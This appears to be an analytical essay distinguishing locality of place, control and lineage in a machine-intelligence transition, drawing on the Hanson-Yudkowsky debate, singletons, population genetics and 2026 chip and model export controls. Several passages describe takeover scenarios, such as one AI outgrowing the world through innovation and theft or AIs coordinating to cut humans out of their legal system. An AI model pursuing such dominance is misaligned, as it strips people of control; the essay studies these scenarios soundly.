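# Kinds of locality in a transition to machine intelligence: place, control and lineage

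## What it means for a transition to be local

A transition to machine intelligence is a period in which machine minds come to do most of the work and thinking that humans did before. These minds might be AI systems like those companies now train, or emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. Economists and AI researchers have argued since 2008 about whether such a transition would be "local", but they have used the word in several senses. It can mean that the new activity sits in one city or country, that a single company, government or machine decides what all the machine minds do, or that most of the minds are copies of one person or one trained AI system. One of these could be true without the others. For example, ten billion copies of one woman could work for thousands of rival firms on every continent.

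A forecast about place, control or lineage therefore doesn't extend to the other two unless someone can show how one causes another. Much of the dispute is about whether copies of one original would act together, which would link lineage to control.

### Emulations

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had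 none. An emulation would therefore start life with the memories, skills and loyalties of a known human being, including any feelings she has about copies of herself.

To make a brain emulation, researchers would record the brain at work, map its wiring, and then fit a computer model to both sets of data. Current mapping methods destroy the brain, because technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one. By late 2025 researchers had mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit-fly brains, but no method had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single cells and single pulses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

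The original is the person whose brain supplies the model. All emulations descended from one original form a clan, however different they have become. Similar terms apply to artificial systems, where the original is a trained model and its running copies are instances.

### The debate of 2008

The dispute over locality began on Overcoming Bias, a blog shared by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their posts from late 2008, their comments on those posts, and guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

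Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It sells little and keeps its main improvements private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what it would take to convince them that such a firm had even a tiny chance of success. A few days later he asked why anyone should think a small team with a self-improving AI had a better chance.

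As Kaj Sotala notes in a summary written for the book, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few developments had ever matched it in impact or risk. Hanson expected emulations to come first, while Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky above 10%.

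Hanson later described the event more fully in his book *The Age of Em*, and *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the passage at length. In a "local explosion", one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a world scale. They find a large innovation in the AI's design, which quickly leads them to several more. The AI becomes better than the rest of the world combined at some mixture of innovation and theft, its resources grow accordingly, and within days to months it has more power than the rest of the economy. Hanson thinks the story resembles the plot of a comic book. Whether he is right depends largely on whether there are powerful insights into the design of minds that one team could find first and keep secret.

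### What the debaters meant by "local"

Hanson had used the word "local" before the debate, in a 1999 essay called "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky is self-sufficiency), parts of which he posted in November 2008. In the essay, a "local singularity" is one in which sudden advances in one small group let it grow big enough to take over everything. He argued that this idea assumes a technology that is both very powerful and autonomous, in that its progress depends only on advances the group can keep producing by itself. He considered this a common error among futurists, and grouped it with the belief in space colonies that need nothing from Earth and factories that make everything they use.

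The comparison with factories introduced another sense of "local". In the comments, Hanson distinguished local production, in which a plant makes its own inputs, from a system in which it imports them. He added that automated production need not be local, since separate groups could each automate one stage of the work and ship parts to one another. In "Emulations Go Foom", his post on how the first emulations might reach the market, he acknowledged that the leading project could enormously enrich its "shareholders and local residents". Here "local" refers to place, and the two groups may hardly overlap, since shareholders can live anywhere.

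Yudkowsky used "local" to describe improvements that stay where they arise. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he argued that AI systems with different designs cannot easily trade what they have learned. Two such systems may each form a concept of the same apple, but each stores the concept in its own internal language, and a useful change to one system's code will not fit the other. An AI would therefore do its own mental work and keep the gains. He made an exception for AIs of the same design whose makers had built them to share such content within their "code-clade", a family of programs with related code. Their gains would stay within one lineage but could spread among any number of separate machines.

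By 7 December Hanson had concluded that locality was "the real sticking point". In his post of that day, "Wrapping Up", he wrote that past trends suggested the whole world might shift, over several years sometime in the coming century, to growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. Yudkowsky was positing a much higher rate for a single project. Both men were predicting extremely fast growth, but speed alone does not put one project ahead of the rest. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the capacity of the rest of the world. To catch up, it must double about twenty more times than the rest does in the same period. If both double every month, the project stays at a millionth.

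Yudkowsky did not find that possibility reassuring. In a comment under Hanson's post "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?" he wrote that he feared "nonlocal AI fooms" as well, because a population of AIs would have no trouble in coordinating to cut humans out of its legal system. No single AI outgrows the other AIs in that story, but together they outgrow us. (Hanson's answer, under an earlier post, was that the AIs would want to preserve the institutions that kept the peace among themselves.)

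Shulman did the most to bring descent into the argument. In a 2008 comment on "Emulations Go Foom", he wrote that the first project to succeed could choose a few clever people with a common ideology and copy them until it had millions of workers with the same aims. Copying would make it easy to build cartels, groups that act together against outsiders, and these would be larger and more cohesive than any before. Hanson replied, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Shulman later developed the idea into an account of "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members accept their own deletion for the sake of shared aims. The cartel in his 2008 comment buys up computers in several countries, so workers with few ancestors and one purpose are spread around the world.

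### Place, control and lineage

Three definitions are enough to keep these matters apart.

Locality of place is the degree to which the transition's machines and activity are concentrated in a few locations. This depends on what counts as a location. Five cities may lie in five countries or in one, and the number of cities matters little to a government that can send police into all of them.

Locality of control is the degree to which a few parties decide what the machine minds do. Those parties could be owners, governments, a single AI, or the minds themselves, and a change in the law can shift control without anyone moving a machine. In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described possible legal positions for cheap emulations. They might exist illegally and without papers, or as slaves of their makers. They might be free and rent their hardware, at the risk of eviction if they fail to pay, or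 be free but in debt, at the risk of repossession. Hanson thought his economic conclusions did not depend much on which of these was common, but the number of controllers does depend on it. If a thousand firms own ten billion emulations, at most a thousand parties are in control, whereas ten billion free emulations might mean ten billion controllers. Indebted emulations fall somewhere between, depending on how much their creditors can make them do.

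Locality of lineage is the extent to which machine minds descend from a few originals. It depends on history, so two emulations copied from the same original belong to one clan even if they diverged twenty years ago and have since become enemies. Whether members of a clan agree is one of the main points in dispute, so the definition shouldn't settle it by counting only copies that still think alike. Tracing lineage also requires a starting point, because otherwise all human originals would trace back to the same early ancestors. The natural starting point is the scan for an emulation and the end of training for an AI, although a firm that trains a finished model further produces something partly descended from it and partly new.

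By these definitions, Hanson's local residents and self-sufficient factories concern place, and his small group that takes over the world concerns control. Yudkowsky's self-contained AI fits none of the three definitions, because his claim was about how knowledge spreads. That is one possible cause of concentrated control, but the AI he had in mind could run in data centres on three continents. The definitions also make it easier to state some opinions that otherwise look inconsistent. Hanson, for example, expects little locality of control but much locality of lineage. He thinks a local explosion is very unlikely, but he also forecasts that copies of a fairly small number of people would do most of the work in an economy of emulations.

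### Singletons

The extreme of concentrated control is a singleton, a term Bostrom (2005) uses in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

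Very different regimes meet this definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart, and a "transcending upload" (a human mind transferred to a computer and then enhanced until it can dominate the world). A singleton may contain many kinds of independent agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does now, and its inhabitants may choose its policy by election. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions. But a world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

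The definition of a singleton concerns only control. Its machines may be in one building or spread across the solar system, and its minds may descend from one ancestor or a billion.

Bostrom uses the term "agency" very broadly. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency and hence as a singleton. He would say the same of a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another, provided that it produced coordinated behaviour across the whole of society. Lineage might therefore bear on control. A world made up mostly of one person's copies would be a candidate for a singleton without a ruler, if the copies kept their original values and those values led them to cooperate. The coordination condition seems as necessary here as it is for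 the moral code, because copies with the same desire can still conflict, for example if each wants to be head of the same department.

It also matters whether a party rules or only has the option to. Yudkowsky, in "Singletons Rule OK", defines a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to leave "a local entity" with the option of becoming a singleton. He insists that this implies nothing about whether the entity would take the option, or would harm anyone if it did. Later writers call such an option a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others if it chooses. Hanson found little comfort in the distinction, because announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world "sure sounds like total war to me".

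A singleton can also form without a local explosion. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, and a technological breakthrough is only one of the routes he considers. Support for a world authority might grow gradually as problems that need global coordination get worse, or quickly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars. Yudkowsky had a similar fallback plan. If minds proved unable to improve themselves fast enough for any of them to take over, he would try to have emulations set up a central constitution under majority rule, so that a transition that began with many controllers would end with one.

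### Counting originals, places and controllers

A simple measure shows how far apart the three kinds of locality can lie. Take each group's share of the total, square the shares, add up the squares, and divide one by the sum:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The effective number of groups is one divided by the sum of the squares of the groups' shares. It is the number of equal-sized groups that would be equally concentrated. Four groups with a quarter each give four, and the number falls towards one as one group grows at the expense of the rest. Economists use the sum of squares to judge how concentrated a market is, and political scientists use its inverse to count the parties in a parliament. The sum is also the probability that two members picked at random belong to the same group.

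In a hypothetical world of 10 billion emulations, 6 billion (60%) are copies of one person, and 400 other originals supply 10 million copies (0.1%) each. The emulations are split equally among five cities and among 1,000 owners. A plain count gives 401 originals, but the effective number is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. The large clan contributes 0.36 to that sum and the small clans together contribute 0.0004, so the effective number is 1/0.3604, or about 2.8. This world is therefore as concentrated in lineage as one with fewer than three equal clans, although it has five effective places and 1,000 effective controllers.

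In the reverse arrangement, 1,000 originals supply equal numbers of copies, and one owner holds all the copies. The effective number of originals is then 1,000, and the effective number of controllers is one. Place can also vary by itself, as the last row of the table shows.

| Illustrative world | Effective originals | Effective places | Effective controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant original, many owners | 2.8 | 5 | 1,000 |
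| Many originals, one owner | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Many originals and owners in one city | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A single master controls the minds in the middle row, even though they come from a thousand different originals. The top row has no such master, though someone told only that most of its minds were copies of one person might well picture a tyranny.

The measure has weaknesses, some of them serious. The largest share dominates it, so if the 400 minor originals in the first world became 4,000, each with a tenth as many copies, the effective number would still round to 2.8, though a historian would surely consider that world more diverse.

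Separate totals for lineage and control also don't show how the two overlap. Each of the 1,000 owners might employ six million copies of the common original and four million other workers. Alternatively, 600 owners might employ only those copies, while each of the other 400 employs a single small clan. The effective numbers are the same in both cases. But if the large clan stopped work, every owner in the first case would lose 60% of its workforce. In the second, 600 owners would lose all their workers, while the other 400 would lose none and might benefit.

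The choice of what to count also matters. Emulations can run at different speeds, so a head count may be a poor guide to who does the thinking. If one of the small clans, with 10 million members, ran a thousand times faster than everyone else, it would make up a thousandth of the population but do about half of the world's thinking.

The difficulty is greater for control, because a party's power does not follow from the number of workers it commands, or even from their output. If ten parties each command a tenth of the workers, the effective number of controllers is ten. But if one of them has all the weapons, it may rule the other nine, although no share of the workforce has changed. A count by weapons would give one, and a count by money or legal authority might give a different number. Bostrom's definition works better in this case because it depends on who can defeat every challenge,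 which a party with a tenth of the workers may be able to do.

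## How local the human, farming and industrial transitions were

Human population and output began to grow far faster twice in the last 10,000 years, with the farming and industrial revolutions. An earlier transition produced humans. Hanson argued in 2008 that the group that started each transition gained less from it than the group that started the one before. He inferred that a single AI project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. Most of his evidence concerns who left descendants, so it bears directly on lineage and only indirectly on control.

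### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson gives his growth figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Over about two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from some 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population then doubled about every 900 years. World output now doubles about every 15 years. The change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry took a few centuries, each less than the doubling time of the era before it.

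| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | | 8,300 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250-fold | 30 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60-fold | 0.5 |

(The last column assumes 30 years to a generation.)

Another speed-up of 60-fold to 250-fold would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson forecasts a week to a month, which is closer to the result of his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). That paper fitted a sequence of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the best fit, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years and doesn't outweigh the older economy until 2020, so the 15-year doubling time comes from a transition still under way.

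The same paper has a way of measuring how far each new way of life replaced the old one. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new, Hanson combines them as

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. When a is above 1, they compete and the switch is sharp. When a is below 1, each makes the other more productive and the change is gradual. Hanson's fit gave 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. This makes sense, since farmers and foragers wanted the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for factories and factory technology improved farming. It also suggests why foragers might have fared worse when farming spread than farmers did when industry spread.

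*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, instead of dividing the period into separate eras. The growth rate is proportional to y^B, where y is output, and random shocks push output above or below the trend. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. On such a curve the farming and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations", and it becomes harder to say when a transition started or who was first. But these curves also reach infinity on a definite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047, and a similar curve fitted in 1960 to world population gave 13 November 2026.

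### What the first movers gained

Hanson's June 2008 Overcoming Bias post, *History of Transition Inequality*, compared the gains of first movers in past transitions. He began with the origin of multicellular organisms, when one probably tiny lineage soon came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. A reader objected that such organisms dominate only the small part of life that humans like to look at. For the human transition, Hanson cited population bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of everyone now alive, and migrations out of Africa in which later waves almost completely displaced earlier ones.

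Geneticists can now test that "almost". According to *North African Populations Carry the Signature of Admixture with Neandertals*, their first estimate, that people outside Africa share 1% to 4% of their genome with Neanderthals, rested on only five present-day genomes, three of them non-African. *An Archaic Reference-Free Method to Jointly Infer Neanderthal and Denisovan Introgressed Segments* puts the current figure at 2% to 3%, with 0.2% in some African populations, and reports that Papuans carry a further 3% to 4% from the Denisovans, another extinct group. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* reports that Neanderthal segments in 4,091 non-African genomes had about four times as many matches with western Neanderthals as with eastern ones. It also reports gene flow from early relatives of modern humans into Neanderthals.

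Today's share probably understates the original mixing, because natural selection has removed some Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthal ancestry is 1.54 times the average in the fifth of the genome with the fewest functional parts, where selection has the least to act on. *Outstanding questions in the study of archaic hominin admixture* therefore puts the starting level above 3%, and mentions other estimates that are much higher. Even so, Hanson's description is still accurate about ancestry. It is less certain as a claim about competition, because a 3% share could mean that newcomers drove out nearly all the earlier inhabitants, or that there were few earlier inhabitants to begin with.

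His estimates for farming have held up less well. He wrote that invading farmers supplied about 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, because locals learned the new methods fast enough to survive. Ancient DNA from Europe points to much more replacement. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* reports that early farmers from Anatolia, now in Turkey, account for about 80% of the ancestry of Europe's mixed farming population, and local hunter-gatherers for 20%. Archaeologists long debated whether farming spread through migration or imitation, and genetic evidence has shifted the argument decisively towards migration, according to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*.

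The genetic effect of farming's arrival varied greatly from place to place. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* added 317 ancient genomes to the record and found a boundary running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, farming arrived with a large shift to Anatolian ancestry, which reached the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and Denmark about 5,900 years ago, but the study found no comparable shift to the east. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow in Stone Age* reports that, among 30 individuals from the farming period and the early copper age, the share of local hunter-gatherer ancestry ranged from 9% to 20% in Romania and from 9% to 97% in Poland. This share tended to rise over time, as farmers and the remaining foragers had children together.

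A population with 2.5% Neanderthal ancestry has about 1.05 effective ancestral groups, and one with an 80:20 mix of farmer and forager ancestry has about 1.5. Hanson was therefore right that lineage was less concentrated after the farming transition than after the human one, but the difference was smaller than he thought.

Farmers got more food from an acre than foragers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that nobody chose this result, and that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The spread of farming through western Europe therefore had considerable locality of lineage but hardly any locality of control.

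Industry reversed that combination. Hanson estimated that western Europeans made up about 18% of the world's population in 1500, and he thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them. He put their gain in descendants at less than a factor of 2.5. (Fifty divided by 18 is nearer 2.8, but either figure is small next to the gains in the earlier transitions.) He added that they had gained more in economic output. They certainly gained more in power, since by 1914 western European governments ruled nearly all of Africa and much of Asia. A reader of his post complained that inequalities of power matter and genetic ones don't. If so, the trend may run the other way, because no band of foragers or farming village ever governed a comparable share of the world.

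### Three proposed causes

The next day, in the Overcoming Bias post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested three reasons why first movers had gained less with each transition. An "outside view" is a forecast based on the statistics of similar past cases, and an "inside view" is one based on imagined details of the case at hand.

Each doubling of the economy takes fewer generations now than it did in the foraging and farming eras. Hanson assumes that a first mover's head start, before others find similar innovations, lasts for a fixed fraction of the doubling time. If it lasts for one whole doubling, and the leading lineage has 0.1% more surviving children per generation than its rivals during that time, then among foragers the lineage grows about 4,000-fold relative to the others over 8,300 generations. Among farmers it gains 3% over 30 generations, and in the industrial era it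 gains 0.05% over half a generation.

This argument could easily reverse for machine minds. Hanson conceded that it is sensitive to changes in generation time, and a computer can copy an emulation far faster than parents can raise a child. If copying took an hour, about 700 generations would fit into a one-month doubling time, although available hardware would limit how many copies could run.

It also matters whether a head start shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. One reader suggested that a fearful society might take a generation to accept advanced AI, however fast the technology developed. If doublings were monthly, a group that started even one year late would miss twelve of them, and the leader would be 4,096 times larger. The same delay would have put a group less than 0.1% behind in the farming era and about 5% behind in the industrial era.

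Hanson's next reason is that lineages have become better at sharing information. A gene for a better brain passes only to descendants, so it can spread only if its carriers displace everyone else, whereas a neighbour can learn to plant wheat by watching. This explains why the human transition was so lopsided, but the European evidence makes the argument less convincing for farming. Hunter-gatherers could have copied the farmers, and some in the east may have, but migrants still supplied most of the later population across much of the west. The outcome seems to depend on how quickly people learn compared with how quickly newcomers arrive, as well as on whether they can learn at all. If Yudkowsky was right that AIs of different designs cannot easily exchange what they know, their skills would spread more like genes than like farming.

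The remaining reason is that people have come to rely on one another over larger and larger areas, and groups that rely on one another find it harder to displace one another. Hanson says that Britain started the industrial revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of western Europe, while western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. He concluded that the region, rather than the country, was the unit of that revolution, and that a small group would find it even harder to get far ahead of the rest in a more connected world.

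Assadi, by contrast, writes that industry took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and from political marginality to a leading diplomatic and military position. He cites no data for the two percentages, but if they are even roughly right, Britain must have gained a great deal on its neighbours as well. Western Europe already had 18% of the world's people in 1500 and presumably a similar share of its output, so the region as a whole couldn't have multiplied its share by fifteen. Hanson may be right about descendants, and Assadi about wealth and military strength.

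Interdependence also has limits. In Hanson's own example, it protected Britain's trading partners in Europe much better than it protected people in India or the Congo.

### A common forefather without a common ruler

The clearest historical case of concentrated lineage without concentrated control is a male line found across much of Asia. *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols* (Zerjal, Xue and colleagues, 2003) examined the Y chromosomes of 2,123 men. A father passes this chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, so men in one male line have nearly identical copies. Most men had a pattern of their own, but one cluster of closely related patterns appeared in 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. About 8% of men in the region carried it, which would mean about 16 million men, or 0.5% of the world's men.

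Mutations accumulate at a roughly known rate, so Zerjal and colleagues used the small differences within the cluster to estimate that its common forefather lived about 1,000 years ago (range 700 to 1,300), probably in Mongolia. They calculated that chance could not explain such a rapid spread. They attributed it to Genghis Khan, whose male relatives ruled large parts of Asia for generations, had many children and often slaughtered the people they conquered.

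Later work has weakened the link to Genghis Khan. In 2018 Lan-Hai Wei and colleagues studied more than 18,000 men and dated the lineage to about 2,500 years ago, as the anthropologist John Hawks recounts in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde*. They argued that ordinary Mongols already shared the lineage and spread it as the empire expanded. A 2026 study, which Hawks co-authored, examined four people from mausoleums of the Golden Horde, the part of the empire that Genghis Khan's eldest son founded. The three men among them all belonged to the lineage, though one lived in the 1700s, long after the Golden Horde ended. But their branch is much less common today than the main one, according to UW–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire's genetics*. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family and Her Possible Kinship* proposes a different Y lineage for the imperial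 family, based on five graves in eastern Mongolia. Nobody has found Genghis Khan's own grave, so the question remains open.

Millions of men descend from the forefather and nobody commands them all, so it makes little difference to the point about locality whether he was a conqueror's near ancestor or an unknown herdsman from 2,500 years ago. If the original theory is correct, power helped to spread the lineage, but shared descent didn't keep the empire united. Two of Genghis Khan's grandsons, Kublai and Ariq Böke, fought a civil war over the succession from 1260, and the empire soon broke up.

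A clan of emulations would have far more in common than these men do. The Y chromosome holds few genes, and a son receives only half of his father's other DNA. Zerjal and colleagues count about 34 generations back to the founder, so the expected share of his other DNA passed down any single line of descent is one part in 17 billion, or less than one letter of the genome. Many lines lead back to him, though, and in the simplest models about 4% of people in the region carry his version of any given stretch of the ordinary chromosomes. None of the men inherited his memories, plans or opinions, all of which a new emulation would get from its original. The Mongol case therefore shows that shared descent does not always bring shared command, but it is weak evidence about how copies of a whole mind would behave.

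### Whether machine intelligence fits the pattern

Hanson's trend rests on three or four cases. If the size of the first mover's gain varied at random, four cases would fall in descending order one time in 24, and three cases one time in six. He also measures success differently across cases, using share of metabolism in one and number of descendants in others.

Readers also disputed Hanson's choice of cases. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a reader named Tim argued that the proper precedents are "genetic takeovers", in which one carrier of heredity replaces another, as DNA may have replaced RNA. He wrote that learning about AI from farming was like predicting the properties of neutron stars by looking at gold and lead. Hanson replied that a forecaster should collect as much relevant data as possible and use statistical inference to decide what to ignore. Another reader, Steven, thought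 we could learn little from the historical trend once we knew specific facts about AI. "By throwing away enough information you can half-prove anything," he wrote. Hanson considered this the standard excuse for preferring an inside view. Hanson has a point, since people planning a project nearly always think it is exceptional, but with so few precedents the specific facts deserve considerable weight.

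An AI's owner can keep its code on a private server. Tim observed that farming and industrial methods were hard to hide, because rivals could usually work out how they were done. Britain tried to keep its industrial methods from spreading by banning the emigration of skilled artisans until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843, but industry spread to the Continent anyway. AI firms might guard their secrets better, although know-how also spreads between them through departing staff and published research.

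Tim's other objection was that AI can replace human minds. Farming put nobody out of work, he argued, and people who lost jobs to industry found others. Hanson accepts much of this. His IEEE Spectrum article compares human tasks to land and machine tasks to a rising sea. So far machines have taken over a few tasks at a time and usually raised the value of the rest, but human-level machines could take over a wide range of jobs almost at once. In terms of his growth model, such a transition would look more like farming than industry.

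But machines could replace human workers everywhere without any one project dominating. The danger of a single winner is greater if machines replace workers and projects also keep what they learn secret. As Steven noted, information sharing and interdependence would not restrain an AI that didn't need to share what it knew or rely on other thinkers. Such an AI would still need chips and electricity, and at first it would have to buy them from others.

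## How one country or one project could pull ahead

A country can pull ahead in a transition by having most of the machines on its territory, and a project can do so by improving its AI faster than everyone else. Which country leads depends largely on electricity, factories and distance. The argument that one project could pull far ahead depends on secrecy and on how much progress in AI speeds up further progress. A country's lead could also give one project a lead, because a government with many data centres on its territory could give that project the use of all of them.

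### What ties machine minds to places

AI computing is already concentrated in a few countries. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the research group Epoch AI found about 75% of total performance in the United States and about 15% in China. The survey covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so these shares are rough. Taken at face value, they give an effective number of 1.7 countries.

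A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes, and a power station or transmission line takes years to build. Moving data over long distances is much cheaper than moving electricity, so firms build new data centres where they can get power and send the results elsewhere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade. At that point a country with spare power might have an advantage over one with better researchers.

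Advanced chips are easy to ship, but very few places can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, largely to American designs and with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. A government with authority over one of these firms can restrict who gets chips, even if it has hardly any data centres of its own.

Communication delay matters much more to fast minds than to people. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message from London to New York and its reply take at least 56 milliseconds. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would experience that as nearly a minute. It would have to be within 100 kilometres of the other speaker to get an answer in what feels like one second. Fast emulations who work together would therefore crowd into the same cities, while slow ones could live anywhere. Delay also constrains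 today's AI models, though less. During training, thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, which favours one large site or several close together, but a finished model can run wherever a chip is free.

A data centre is also under the jurisdiction of the country it stands in, whose police can enter it. Other governments may have some control over the same machines through the firms that supply or own them, and the United States used such control twice in 2026.

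### Control at a distance

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Those restrictions covered shipments, so Chinese labs could still rent chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet, which they did. The labs controlled what ran on those chips even though the chips were in other countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule that took effect on November 19 to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about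 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and leading AI companies have trained models on clusters more than a hundred times as large. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so splitting the work among buildings doesn't avoid it. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the purpose is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. BIS had already moved in this direction in May, with guidance described in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). Under that guidance, the licence requirement for chips also covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in embargoed countries, wherever those subsidiaries operate.

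A data centre in Malaysia might have a Chinese customer and need American permission. Its computing is Malaysian by place, but Malaysia may have less say over it than the Chinese customer or the American government. Place still matters in the rules, since the November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that buyers there might divert them. The rule exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters even in those countries, although their suppliers must report the transactions.

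This control is limited. The US government can stop a Chinese lab from using certain chips, but it can't decide what the lab trains on the chips it has. The restriction also gives the lab a reason to buy from Chinese manufacturers, whose chips may be worse but are harder for American officials to withhold.

In the other case, Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. As Cody (2026) points out in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order therefore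 cut off Americans as well as users on every other continent, without anyone having to touch a machine outside the company's control.

On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of approved organisations. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted customers, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and the company began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

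Cody thinks the reversal showed how hard it was to keep the restriction in place while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic had made a similar point at the start. It understood that the government was worried about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration had shown. Anthropic did agree to additional safeguards before the government relented, so the order may have been quite effective as a bargaining tool.

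The letter worked because Anthropic keeps its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and sends customers only the output. If the company had published the weights, people could have kept running their own copies despite the letter, and the government and Anthropic would both have lost much of their control. The November chip rule formally abolished an export classification for model weights, which was part of a January 2025 rule that BIS had declined to enforce.

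Outsiders can't easily tell how far this control now extends. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

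### Why one nation is not already far ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a runaway project that would win by improving itself. Yudkowsky later recognised that the economy poses a puzzle for this idea. Discoveries help people make further discoveries, and if returns to knowledge compound in this way, the country that knows most should keep drawing further ahead. Yet the leading nations are not vastly ahead of the runners-up.

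Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that knowledge doesn't stay within borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already worked out. But the human lead over chimpanzees kept growing because, as Hanson had also argued, genes don't spread to outsiders as ideas do. In Yudkowsky's view, compounding produces a runaway leader only when the gains stay with whoever made them.

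He also thought an AI could compound its gains much faster than a country can, and he explained this by analogy with the first nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons per old one, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In Enrico Fermi's reactor of December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

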